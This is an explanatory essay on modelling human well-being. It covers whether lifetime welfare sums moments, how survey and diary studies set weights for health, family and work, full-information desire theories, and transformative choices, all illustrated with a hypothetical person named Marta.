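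The lists alone don't show the builder which explanation is correct, because hedonism, desire theory and Skelton's hybrid theory could all put play on the list for children. This may not matter much for everyday decisions, since Skelton observes that hedonists recommend much the same pursuits for children as everyone else does. It matters in cases such as the two afternoons, which are equally happy and differ only in worth.

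### Whether a life is the sum of its moments

Suppose a builder can score Marta correctly at every age. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that adding such scores would generally give the wrong score for a whole life. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success with one that begins in bliss and ends in misery. The table gives both lives invented scores for four periods of equal length, and includes a third life that declines from a higher score.

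| | Rising life | Falling life | Falling from higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Youth | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Middle age | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Old age | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| **Plain sum** | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| **Later periods count more (0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3)** | 22.0 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
| **One point off for each fall** | 20 | 17 | 24 |

The first two lives have equal sums, but Velleman thinks most people would judge the rising life to be better for the person who lives it. An objector could say that they are secretly imagining the joys of old age as greater than those of childhood. Velleman doubts this, because he thinks that, if asked, they would say a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse, other things being equal. He also objects that, on the additive view, every good year guarantees a minimum that later disasters can't reduce. This second argument is weaker, because someone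 who has had a wonderful childhood really has had something that later misery can't take away, and a defender of the additive view can accept that.

Michael Slote explains the preference for the rising life by giving more weight to what happens late in life, as in the second row of totals. Velleman thinks this explanation is wrong. A politician who was offered ten years of success, and knew nothing else about his life, would probably not care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties. He would care only if he learned that the later success would be the culmination of a long struggle, or that the early success would come just before a collapse. Weighting also allows enough early happiness to make up for any later decline, which is why the third life has a higher total than the rising one. Velleman thinks some bad turns in a life cannot be offset in this way.

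His best example keeps the timing fixed. A politician spends years out of office and then either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires. He is equally well off at every moment in both versions, but his struggle leads to his success in the first and turns out to have been unnecessary in the second. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage may lead to a happy one with the same person or end in divorce and a happy second marriage. If the lives in each pair differ in value, no calculation from the momentary scores can be right, even one that takes their order into account, because both lives have the same scores in the same order.

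A defender of the sum can deny that the scores are the same. Perhaps the man who earned his success is better off on the day he takes office than the lottery winner is on the day he collects his cheque, because achievement is good for him at that time. This is a serious reply, and Velleman does not quite answer it by insisting that the moments are equal. But if the reply is right, the man's score that day depends on what came before, so a snapshot of his circumstances would not be enough to determine it.

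Philosophers disagree about whether well-being over a whole life is the sum of well-being at each moment. Ben Bradley defends the sum. Dale Dorsey tries to reconcile it with the importance of order by letting later events affect how well off a person was earlier, so that a struggle was better for the person at the time if it eventually succeeds. Velleman rejects this because people do not say that a miserable youth was less bad when its hopes come true decades later. Ben Bramble rejects momentary well-being and holds that only whole lives can go well or badly for someone. Velleman keeps both kinds of well-being and denies that either can be calculated from the other. A momentary score leaves out how that moment interacts with the rest of life, much as a judgement of someone's finances leaves out their health.

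Velleman also thinks that a cow has no interest in its life as a whole, because it cannot think of itself as lasting through time and so cannot care about the order in which good things happen to it. A newborn presumably can't either. If he is right, a model should give a newborn a score for today and no separate score for how its life story is going, even though the newborn will grow into someone for whom that story matters. This is another way the appropriate standard might depend on age, and it follows from a single explanation.

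### What this does to the model

If the additive view is true, a builder can score each date separately and add up the results:

V = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ

Fixed weights for different ages don't change this much, since each date still makes its own contribution. The rule that takes off a point for each fall does change it. A 6 in youth costs nothing after a childhood of 4, but it costs a point after a childhood of 8, so nobody can say what the 6 contributes without looking at its neighbour. If Velleman is right about the lottery, even the full sequence of scores is too little, and the builder needs

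V = F(h)

where h is the history of the whole life, including which events led to which. This is still a function. The difficulty is that nobody has written down F, and Velleman's examples give a few comparisons between lives without any general rule for the others.

Whether today's score depends on the past or the future makes a large practical difference. If it depends on the past, the model's builder can include the person's history among their circumstances. If it depends on the future, the information available today is not enough to determine it. On Dorsey's view, dependence on the future would also affect ordinary studies of well-being. If a training course makes people's earlier efforts worthwhile, it also raises how well off they were before it began, so a researcher who measured them before and after the course would have to correct the first measurement.

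Suppose Marta spends the years from 35 to 45 setting up a small school. The work is exhausting, and she scores 4 for well-being throughout. If the school thrives, the decade might add as much to her life as a decade at 7 ordinarily would. If it closes, the decade might add only as much as one at 2. If both outcomes are equally likely, a model could report an expected 4.5 and revise it once the outcome is known. On Velleman's view, the 4 remains a true record of how she was doing at the time either way. At 40 she might consider leaving for an easier job, which would make the next five years pleasanter but mean the previous five were wasted effort. Velleman thinks she has a real interest in both the pleasanter years and the better story, but he gives no rate at which a model could trade one for the other.

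## Setting the weights of health, family, work and other parts of life

Each good on a builder's list needs a weight. For things that people buy, economists can infer weights from prices. A shopper will usually adjust her basket until an extra dollar spent on bread would do her as much good as an extra dollar spent on apples, so prices indicate how much she values a little more of each. Health, friendship and self-respect have no prices. Official indices such as the UN's Human Development Index, which combines longevity, education and income, use ad hoc weights instead. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues made perhaps the most developed attempt to do better. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012), they asked Americans to choose between imaginary futures and calculated the weights from their answers.

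### Weights from imaginary choices

The team first compiled a list of 136 aspects of well-being. They took some from national surveys and psychologists' questionnaires, and many more from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists. They added others after discussion among themselves. For example, they broke religion down into 15 aspects that people who aren't religious may also value, such as having people around who share one's beliefs. Of the 136 aspects, 113 concern a person's own life and 23 concern society, such as equality of opportunity. The team does not claim that the list is complete, and all the sources were in English.

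In December 2011 the respondents made a series of choices online. Each choice was between two options for the next four years, which differed in two, three, four or six aspects and were otherwise the same. One option might be slightly better for the respondent's health and the other much better for her sense of purpose. She marked how strongly she preferred one to the other. A computer picked the aspects and the sizes of the differences at random, which made it possible to separate aspects that often go together in real life, such as good health and more money. The main analysis covers 4,608 people and leaves out everyone who finished in under eight minutes, because the fastest respondents' choices depended much less on what the options contained.

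To get the weights, the team fitted an equation to all the choices about personal life at once:

P = α + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + β₁₁₃d₁₁₃ + error

P is the strength of preference, from −1 for one option to +1 for the other. Each d is the difference between the options in one aspect, on the same scale, and α measures any tendency to favour the option on one side of the screen. Each β is the *relative marginal utility* of an aspect, meaning the value of a little more of it compared with a little more of the others. Health has a β of 0.42, so if health changes from being much better under the first option to being much better under the second, the average preference moves by 42% of the scale's length.

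| Aspect of the respondent's own life | Weight (β) |
|---|---|
| Overall well-being of self and family | 0.46 |
| Happiness of family | 0.43 |
| Health | 0.42 |
| Being a good, moral person | 0.40 |
| Quality of family relationships | 0.37 |
| Financial security | 0.34 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.31 |
| Feeling happy | 0.26 |
| Quality of experience at work | 0.10 |
| Social status | −0.06 |
| Power over other people | −0.09 |

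People value life satisfaction and happiness, which governments most often ask about, but they value family, health and financial security more. But when respondents voted on imaginary national policies, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had the highest weight, at 0.39.

The weights for personal choices were similar across groups. The correlation between men's and women's weights was 0.91, and the lowest correlation between any two groups was 0.86, for liberals and moderates. But some aspects differed a lot, such as a sense of purpose, which ranked 9th among people who regularly attend religious services and 72nd among those who don't.

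The method depends on people's stated choices matching what they really prefer. Benjamin and colleagues admit that this is surely false in some cases. Much other evidence suggests that people care about status, and the researchers suspect that respondents reported the preferences they would like to have. They don't see this as entirely a flaw, since considered preferences may be a better guide to what is good for a person than the preferences that drive her behaviour.

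A more technical problem, which more data could solve, is that aspects of well-being may overlap. Life satisfaction has a weight of 0.31 and feeling that one's activities are worthwhile has a weight of 0.28, but an index that included both might count the same thing twice. The team proposes to test for this by offering people a rise in both at once. If people value the joint rise less than the sum of the two separate rises, the aspects overlap.

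### Why the weights hold only near a person's present life

A marginal utility is the value of a *little* more of something, given what a person has now. Suppose that Marta at 80 has a health score of 4 and a family score of 9, and that her true well-being is the product of the two. An extra point of health would add 9 to her well-being and an extra point of family would add 4, so a perfect survey would measure her weights as 9 for health and 4 for family. The table applies these weights to other lives she might have.

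| | Health | Family | Index (9 × health + 4 × family) | True well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 | 9 | 72 | 36 |
| Slightly healthier | 5 | 9 | 81 | 45 |
| Much healthier, nearly alone | 10 | 3 | 102 | 30 |
| Closer family, worse health | 3 | 10 | 67 | 30 |

The index correctly rates the small improvement in health. But it badly overrates the life in which she is much healthier but nearly alone, giving it the highest score although she would be worse off. If she were surveyed again in that life, her weights would be 3 for health and 10 for family.

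Benjamin and colleagues show that if people prefer a balanced mixture of goods to extremes, a fall in the index means the person is definitely worse off, even after a large change. If the index rises after a large change, she may be better or worse off. They recommend repeating the survey regularly, as statisticians do with prices.

Repeating the survey keeps an index current as someone's life slowly changes, but it doesn't help her decide whether to emigrate or have a child, because her current weights may not apply to the life she is considering. A survey could in principle cover all her preferences by asking her to compare every possible life with every other, but the number of comparisons grows exponentially with the number of aspects. Each comparison would also involve two long lists, and people probably judge unfamiliar situations less reliably.

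### A later survey that starts from each person's own life

The first survey did not record how well respondents' lives were going. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) did, for 126 aspects of life that the team chose from a list of more than 2,000. Paid online workers in the United States rated each aspect of their own lives from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes from those ratings, such as a rise from 58 to 62. If someone prefers 4 more points of family happiness to 6 more points of having her traditions honoured, a point of family happiness is worth more to her than 1.5 points of the other. The team collected over a million such choices from 3,358 people, and their main estimates use 574,282 choices by the 896 who completed enough of the survey.

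The results resemble the earlier ones, but the differences between aspects are much larger. Among parents, one point of their children's health was worth about 67 points of an average aspect. Life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average, and status concerns were again near the bottom. Measuring each aspect in units of the typical spread of people's ratings hardly changed the order.

For many aspects, people who already had a lot gave less weight to having more. But the team explains that a builder could only partly calculate someone's weights from their present situation, because people can have little of something for different reasons. It may be hard to get, like good health in old age, in which case they will usually value more of it highly. Or they may not much want it. A low score for adventure, for example, could come from someone who is trapped at home or someone who likes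 it there.

Age and sex don't help much in setting the weights, because weights differed far more within demographic groups than between them. Older people gave more weight to physical health, but calm, freedom from stress and time with loved ones had much the same weight at all ages.

The sample was not representative of Americans, and some respondents may have wanted to look good. The team asked people which aspects others would be embarrassed to admit wanting, and their answers accounted for about 15% of the variation in the average weights. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2020) had earlier written in *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators* that such measures were not yet ready to compete with the traditional ones.

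Treating these figures as weights of *well-being* raises a more basic difficulty, because people may value things for reasons other than their own benefit. A mother may give her daughter's health enormous weight because she loves her, not because she expects to benefit. If so, the 67 is partly a measure of what the mother values, and an index of her own well-being should use a smaller number. Adding up the indices of everyone in the family would also count the daughter's health several times. Better surveys would not remove this difficulty, because even perfectly accurate evidence of what the mother wants may not show how much of it is good for her.

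### Asking people what is important to them

Asking each person how important health or family is to them, and using the answers as weights, would be much easier than estimating weights from choices. The team's later work gives this approach some support. Across the 126 aspects, average importance ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the weights estimated from choices. But because the relationship is with the logarithm, a step up in rated importance *multiplies* the weight. On the team's fitted line, an increase of one standard unit in importance corresponds to a weight roughly four times as large. Using the ratings themselves as weights would therefore make the parts of life look much more equal than they are.

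This correlation also concerns averages. It shows that people in general can say which parts of life matter most, but modelling one person requires ratings that show how that person's weights differ from other people's. Rohrer and Schmukle (2018), in *Individual Importance Weighting of Domain Satisfaction Ratings does Not Increase Validity*, tested whether importance ratings do this, using data from 5,049 American adults in a long-running national survey. Each person rated the importance of ten parts of life, such as health, work and faith, and their satisfaction with each. They also answered five questions about their satisfaction with life as a whole. If the importance ratings capture real personal weights, using them to weight the ten satisfaction ratings should improve predictions of the overall answers.

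The table shows how much of the variation in overall life satisfaction each method explained. The figures for the last two methods come from testing the formula on people whose answers were not used to fit it.

| How the ten satisfaction ratings are combined | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 48.4% |
| Average importance ratings, the same for everyone | 48.7% |
| Each person's own importance ratings | 48.9% |
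| Weights fitted to the data, the same for everyone | 51.1% |
| Fitted weights that also vary with each person's importance ratings | 51.2% |

Giving different parts of life different weights helped a little. Letting the weights differ between people added almost nothing, and by itself contributed about 0.01 of a percentage point to the last figure.

Weighting satisfaction scores by importance makes little difference to the average, partly because people gave such similar importance ratings. About 97% called a good family life very or extremely important, and every part of life had an average importance above 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. If someone scores 4 for satisfaction with her family and 2 for her job, and rates their importance at 4 and 3, her weighted average is 3.14 and her plain average is 3.

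A better formula would probably not be enough. The fitted equation in the last row doesn't require weights to be proportional to the ratings, and it did no better. When Rohrer and Schmukle tested each part of life separately, satisfaction with work and marriage seemed to matter more to people who called them important. But the influence of job satisfaction depended about as much on how important people considered money as on how important they considered their job. Only faith gave a clear result, and it was the part of life whose importance people disagreed about most.

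Other studies have found a larger role for importance. In a national sample from Japan, Tiefenbach and Kohlbacher (2015), in *Individual differences in the relationship between domain satisfaction and happiness*, found that importance mattered in some parts of life but not others. Rohrer and Schmukle object that this analysis included satisfaction with one's purpose in life among the predictors of happiness, which is close to predicting happiness from itself. Their own main sample includes only people who rated their satisfaction with a job, a relationship and a faith, so it leaves out many people whose priorities might be unusual. They got the same result when they repeated the test with 7,439 people and the seven parts of life that apply to nearly everyone.

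### Following the same people from day to day

Rohrer and Schmukle suggested a better test: following each person over time. If Marta's life satisfaction rises and falls with her marriage but not with her work, that is evidence of her own weights, even if she doesn't know them. Rohrer, Seifert and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Effects of Satisfaction With Different Domains of Life* with 439 people, who wrote up to 15 diary entries each, 6,071 in all, about their satisfaction with 14 parts of life and with life in general.

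On average, every part of life had a positive effect on life satisfaction. A one-point rise in satisfaction with the use of leisure time went with a rise of 0.19 in life satisfaction, and the figure for relationships was 0.16. But the effects differed a great deal between people. Their standard deviation, which measures typical distance from the average, was about as large as the average and sometimes larger. If the effects of relationships follow a bell curve whose average and standard deviation are both 0.16, about two-thirds of people have an effect between 0 and 0.32.

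Rohrer and colleagues then tested whether stated importance, age, gender or personality explained the differences, and found no convincing overall pattern. They suggest that this may be partly because the individual estimates were so imprecise. The estimates had reliabilities of about .30, which means that about 30% of their variation came from real differences between people and the rest was error.

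Suppose Marta's diary gives an effect of 0.40 for relationships, against the average of 0.16. Some of that difference is probably luck, so the best guess moves most of the way back to the average:

0.16 + 0.30 × (0.40 − 0.16) = 0.23

Even this figure is very uncertain. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.16, Marta's effect could easily be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.49.

The uncertainty matters when she has a decision to make. Suppose an option would raise her satisfaction with her relationship by one point and lower her satisfaction with her leisure by the same amount. This would lower her score by 0.03 with average weights, but raise it by 0.04 with her corrected weight for relationships. The advice changes, but the range of plausible weights is so wide that neither answer deserves much confidence.

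The diaries are strong evidence that people have different weights. Rohrer and Schmukle's earlier result fits with everyone having the same weights, but it would also occur if people had different weights and their importance ratings failed to capture them. A builder with nothing better may still use average weights for everyone as the best available guess, but it would be a mistake to conclude that Marta's own weights are average.

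The study probably rules out a strong connection between stated importance and weight, but not a modest one, so stated importance could still explain some of the differences. The weights have a reliability of .30, so a true correlation of 0.20 with stated importance would appear as only about 0.11, even if people reported importance perfectly. Chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.09 in a sample of 439. A true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.27 and should have been easy to see.

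More diary entries would raise the reliability, but by the standard formula for the effect of extra measurements, going from .30 to .80 would take about nine times as many, or roughly 130 per person. At one a week, that would take two and a half years. The formula also assumes that Marta's weights stay the same throughout, which becomes less likely the longer she keeps the diary. There is therefore some trade-off between making a personal model precise and keeping it current, although more frequent entries would reduce it.

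### What predicting life satisfaction can show

The two psychological studies judge weights by how well they predict people's ratings of their lives as a whole. This is reasonable evidence, since such ratings vary with people's circumstances in many plausible ways. But some of the agreement between the separate ratings and the overall one has other causes. According to Replication Index's *Beyond Hedonism* (2022), a psychology researcher's blog post, people prone to depression tend to be less satisfied with most parts of life, and equally satisfied people use different numbers on the scale. Either would make someone's ratings of her job, health and whole life rise or fall together. *Life satisfaction and domain satisfaction*, a review of longitudinal studies with 252,647 participants, supports the first explanation by finding that both kinds of satisfaction are stable enough to resemble personality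 traits. The diary study avoids much of this problem by comparing each person with herself, but a good mood could still raise all her ratings on the same day.

Even a perfect prediction would only show how people judge their lives overall, and they may judge badly. Rohrer and Schmukle note that people might give too much weight to income when they sum up their lives. In their data, satisfaction with money had the largest fitted weight, slightly larger than that of family and about twice that of health. A model that used those weights would repeat any such mistake.

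Choice surveys can imply different weights from data on life satisfaction. Suppose a woman leaves her friends and moves to a town she finds dull so that her son can have better medical treatment. Her life satisfaction falls from 8 to 7, but she would do it again. A model that predicts her satisfaction scores the move as a loss, while a model of her choices scores it as a gain. Both models may be accurate. A desire theorist who counts her wishes for her son would say that she is better off, a hedonist would ask how she feels, and a list theorist might point out that she has lost her friends. Modellers therefore have to choose a standard of well-being before they set the weights, because the standard determines which evidence the weights should fit.

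### Goods that cannot replace each other

All these methods add up the parts of life, so enough of one can make up for a loss of another. Many people think some losses can't be made up this way. A larger salary doesn't replace a dead friend, and no number of pleasant evenings seems to compensate for the loss of political freedom. If these people are right, no weights the builder chooses would be correct.

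The reply first distinguishes large amounts from small ones. People often work late when they could have had dinner with a friend, which seems to be an ordinary trade of a little friendship for a little money, though nobody would sell a whole friendship. A weight that holds only near someone's present life is meant for these small trades. It doesn't imply that money could compensate her for losing all her friends.

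For larger changes, a builder can use a rule other than a sum. When Marta's health and family scores were multiplied, a score of 0 for family made her total 0, however healthy she was. Another rule could use the lowest score in any part of life as the total, so improvements elsewhere would not raise the total until the worst part got better.

A model can even give one good absolute priority. John Rawls thought that most people would put basic rights ahead of other goods. Benjamin and colleagues see some support for this in the high weights their respondents gave to freedoms, but a high weight still allows trade-offs. In the respondents' policy choices, freedom of speech and political participation had a weight of 0.29 and low inflation had 0.19, so a large enough improvement in inflation would outweigh a small loss of freedom. To give freedom strict priority, a model can compare options on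 freedom first and use inflation only to break ties. If both are scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, a weighted sum with weights of 11 for freedom and 1 for inflation has the same effect, because one point of freedom then outweighs the largest possible difference in inflation scores.

So the objection defeats a simple sum with moderate weights, but not formal models in general. A version that is harder to answer is that some pairs of goods have no exchange rate at all. Suppose Marta can't say whether a job that would take her away from her friends is better or worse than the one she has. A slightly higher salary at one of them often leaves her just as undecided, though it would settle the choice if the two jobs were exactly equal.

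The surveys could easily miss cases like this. The first survey did not let people answer that they were indifferent. The later one let respondents object that a choice made no sense, but the listed reasons were that an aspect did not apply to them, that the two were too similar or went hand in hand, or that they were indifferent. Anyone who thought the two could not be compared had to write that in. Most people presumably picked one, and the analysis would then treat their answer as evidence of an exchange rate.

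A builder can represent Marta's indecision with a range of weights. Suppose a point of friendship is worth between one and three points of work to her, and no single figure in that range is correct. A job that adds 2 points of work and takes away 1 of friendship is better by 1 at one end of the range and worse by 1 at the other, so the model doesn't rank it. If a higher salary adds another half point to work, the model still doesn't rank the job, because the figures become 1.5 and −0.5. If the job took away only half a point of friendship, it would be better across the whole range.

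This fits her indecision well, but a model that leaves some pairs of options unranked is not comprehensive, and those pairs may include the choices she most wants help with. More diary entries will narrow the range if it is wide only because her diary is short, but not if she has no settled trade-off between friendship and work.

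## Allowing for what people know and do not know

Choice surveys and diaries record how people judge their options, but people are often wrong about what those options are. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic reaches for a glass of petrol and tonic, reasonably believing that it contains gin. Someone who fitted a model to his choices alone would wrongly infer that he likes petrol.

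Most mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose Marta at 35 refuses a tablet that would spare her ten days of hay fever, because it sometimes causes a bad reaction. She thinks the risk is 20%, so her refusal suggests that she considers the reaction at least as bad as 50 days of hay fever (10 ÷ 0.2). The true risk is 2%. A model that assumes she knows this will infer that she considers the reaction at least as bad as 500 days (10 ÷ 0.02). If she refuses the tablet every spring, the model will become more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

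We could solve this problem by asking Marta what she thinks the risk is. But choices can mislead even when the chooser has the facts right. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. Someone who checks their work email at midnight may want to only in the behavioural sense, and a record of their choices would not show the difference.

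The standard way to allow for ignorance is to replace a person's actual preferences with those they would have if fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, shows the appeal of this with two examples in which actual desires don't match what is good for a person. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible, so the marriage would not benefit her. Sobel also imagines having no desire for pineapple, which he has never tasted but would love.

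Philosophers have described the informed person in several ways. John Stuart Mill relied on people who know two pleasures to judge which is better. Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, which Velleman (1988) describes in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*. The person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind every relevant fact that the science of the day accepts. On Brandt's account, what they would want after doing this is good for them.

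### Railton's ideal adviser

Peter Railton's version makes the informed person an adviser, which avoids the mistake of simply copying that person's wants. A map is good for a visitor to Lisbon, even though someone who knew every street there would have no use for one.

Suppose Marta is visiting Lisbon and doesn't know the streets. Railton starts with Marta as she is, with her own character and concerns. He then imagines a second Marta who has full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. The ordinary Marta's good is what this informed Marta would want her to want, considering the ordinary Marta's position. The informed Marta doesn't want a map for herself, but she would want the ordinary Marta to want one.

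Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the adviser cannot want a person to want something it would be irrational for them to want. Suppose the adviser is an informed version of Marta who knows which lottery ticket will win. The ordinary Marta has no reason to prefer that ticket to any other, so the adviser could recommend it only if she had a reliable way to pass on what she knows. Shemmer concludes that what the adviser can recommend depends on what she could convey. This is a sensible limit on advice, but it works less well as an account of what is good for Marta, because the winning ticket would make her rich whether or not anyone could have told her which one it was.

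### Whether the adviser speaks for the person

Connie Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that an ideal adviser may care about different things. Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of her paper, gives the example of someone who freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser has to empathise with the friends to understand fully how uncomfortable this makes them, and will then presumably recommend more tact. But if the real person has no empathy, they may not care about this advice, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would want it.

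Sobel thinks advice can connect with a person without matching their present wants. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and nobody feels alienated by the desires they would form after hearing the answer. Parents tell children to try something because they might like it. This is a good reply for food, because the person who tries the pineapple will enjoy it with the tastes they already have. It is weaker for the tactless friend, because the adviser needed a new emotional capacity as well as new facts. A builder could therefore ask whether the real person would welcome an option after learning about it or trying it, without first becoming someone else.

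The tactless person may also already want to be kinder. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full information against Rosati by treating personal ideals as part of what motivates a person. On that view, even someone with little empathy could have their own reason to listen to the adviser. This defence would not help with someone who has no such ideal.

Another worry is that complete knowledge might change how the adviser values anything. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". People who know they cannot live every life may care more about the one they have. An adviser without that limitation might not share their urgency, and it is unclear why her indifference should count against it.

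### Whether one viewpoint can hold every life

The adviser also has to compare very different lives. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" on all of a person's possible lives, and doubts that anyone could occupy it. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy in principle, because eating one flavour doesn't change a person's taste for the other. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is harder, because a person needs the right sensibilities to appreciate either life fully, and each life destroys the sensibilities that the other requires. Rosati thinks that an adviser who could appreciate both would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

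Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable. Gwern's forum summary, *Against utilitarianism*, sets out the argument as a series of options. If the adviser doesn't live the possible lives, she will miss whatever only experience can reveal. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives will affect how she experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who remembers a hundred possible first kisses can't experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. If she forgets each life before beginning the next, her judgements from inside the different lives may conflict, and she needs some way to combine them.

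Gwern objects that this demands an adviser who never makes a mistake, which is more than anyone asks of other ways of judging. The summary includes several defences of a more modest adviser. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and using points to settle ties and circular rankings, and he thinks the result can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that a good judge can assess a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. One commenter suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend life A and others recommend life B, there may be no fact about which is better.

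Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about their options. A theory that required them to know only what they are capable of knowing would avoid these arguments, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept it. This seems the best option for a builder, because nobody could build the all-knowing adviser and most decisions, such as whether to take the hay fever tablet, don't require her. But reducing what the adviser has to know doesn't settle how she should choose between sympathy and obtuseness.

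Even a single fact can be hard to present neutrally. Velleman objects to Brandt that the same fact can be represented in different ways, and that the representation may affect what a person wants. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 in 100 die. The information is the same, but the patient may be more willing to go ahead after hearing one version than the other. Repeating the facts vividly doesn't solve this, because vividness can make either version more frightening or more reassuring. A builder could present the fact both ways and check whether the preference changes, but if it does, the fact alone doesn't determine which preference is the informed one.

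### Doing without an ideal self

David Enoch questions why a desire theorist should correct desires at all. In an analogy that Sobel quotes, Enoch points out that it makes sense to check a watch's battery because the watch might show the wrong time. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to check. Desire theorists think that desires make things good for people rather than merely detecting what is already good. Enoch concludes that these theorists have no good reason to prefer informed desires, except that informed desires give more plausible answers, which suggests that the theorists are relying on some other standard.

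Sobel replies that information matters because it lets people see accurately what an option would be like. Someone who wants to find their favourite ice cream might cleanse their palate between flavours and vary the order of tasting. They can design this test without knowing which flavour they will prefer. He argues that a desire based on a false picture of an option is not really a desire for the option as it is. This answers Enoch well, because it explains why information matters without assuming in advance what is good for anyone. But it makes the theory depend on an accurate forecast of each option, and Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this justification if it cannot be relied on to produce one.

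Eden Lin argued in a 2019 paper that desire theorists can avoid idealising altogether, although he doesn't accept the desire theory himself (Lin 2021, *Philosopher Spotlight*). The paper proposes "same-world subjectivism", which judges each possible life by the attitudes the person would have in that life. If the woman married her sweetheart, she would not want the marriage, so it would not benefit her. A person who tried pineapple would like it, so trying it would benefit them. The view therefore handles both examples correctly without an ideal adviser. It also meets the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's requirement that a desire theory count only desires that people really have. Giving someone a thing they would want only if they knew more satisfies none of their desires.

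Preferences that have adapted to oppression are one of the usual reasons for idealising, but Lemaire (2020) argues in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* that they count against it. Lin's proposal shows how a theory of actual attitudes might deal with them. Women who have stopped wanting an education can still be better off with one if they would value it once they had it.

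Defenders of idealisation can reply that people's attitudes may rest on mistakes even within the life they are living. A collector might love a painting because he thinks it is a Vermeer, and never learn that it is a forgery. An ideal adviser would tell him that he doesn't really want it. Donald Hubin's approach instead counts only what people want for its own sake. The collector wanted a Vermeer and doesn't have one, so his desire is unsatisfied even though he doesn't know it.

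Someone building a model of human values often has to do the same work under either approach. Lin's rule doesn't use an adviser, but it still requires predicting what Marta's attitudes would be in lives she hasn't lived. The difference between the approaches becomes important when the choice itself would change what she cares about.

### Learning, finding out and being changed

A person may start to choose differently only because they have learned a fact, like the woman who gave up running when her doctor told her it was ruining her knees. People can also find out what they already cared about. Suppose Marta tells everyone that she doesn't mind where she lives, takes a job far inland and feels restless for a year. Then she notices that she has spent every holiday for a decade by the sea. Her values may have stayed the same throughout while her beliefs about them changed.

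People can easily claim after the event that a value was there all along. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, describes a child who hates all violence. As an adult, the child might become a pacifist, or might decide that a state with a monopoly on force is the best way to reduce violence. Either view could look like the natural result of the childhood feeling. Ammann therefore counts a development as real change if it could have gone another way. In Marta's case, the evidence of discovery is that an observer would have predicted her restlessness from her holidays before she moved.

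The clearest cases of real change are what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls *transformative experiences*. Ammann's examples are becoming a parent, immersing oneself in a completely new culture and nearly dying. According to Paul, people can't fully know in advance what such an experience will be like, and it may also change what they care about. Even if better information let them know what it would be like, the experience could still change what they care about.

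Suppose Marta at 28 is deciding whether to have a child, and somehow gets a perfect forecast. The scores are invented.

| | Judged by her values at 28 | Judged by the values she would have as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Having a child | 4 | 9 |
| Remaining childless | 7 | 3 |

She should remain childless according to her present values, but have the child according to the values she would acquire. She already has all four numbers from the forecast. Talking to more parents could make the numbers more accurate, but she would still have to decide whether her earlier or later values should count, which is not a question about missing information.

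Railton's adviser has the same difficulty. She recommends remaining childless if she keeps the values Marta has at 28, but recommends having the child if vividly imagining parenthood changes her as parenthood would. Lin's rule gives a single answer because it judges each life by the values Marta would have in it. Having a child scores 9 and remaining childless scores 7. But this assumes that the two scores are on the same scale, although they come from different sets of values. The rule also seems to recommend taking a pill that would make Marta delighted with whatever she already had, which many people would refuse.

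Some people set out to change their values. Ammann discusses Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which a person pursues something whose value they can only partly grasp. For example, a person bored by opera might take a class to learn to love it. Someone relying on a model of that person's present tastes would advise against the class, while someone who assumed the person already secretly loved opera would approve of it for the wrong reason.

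### Preferences formed by the question

Sometimes even the question changes what people prefer. In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would pay that price for each product. Then they stated the most they would pay for each. They might really have to buy at a price up to that limit, which gave them a reason to answer carefully.

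The digits had nothing to do with the products but strongly affected the students' offers. Students whose digits were in the lowest fifth offered $16 for the keyboard on average, and those in the highest fifth offered $56. Yet nearly all of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. The digits seem to have influenced the general level of their prices but not how they ranked similar products.

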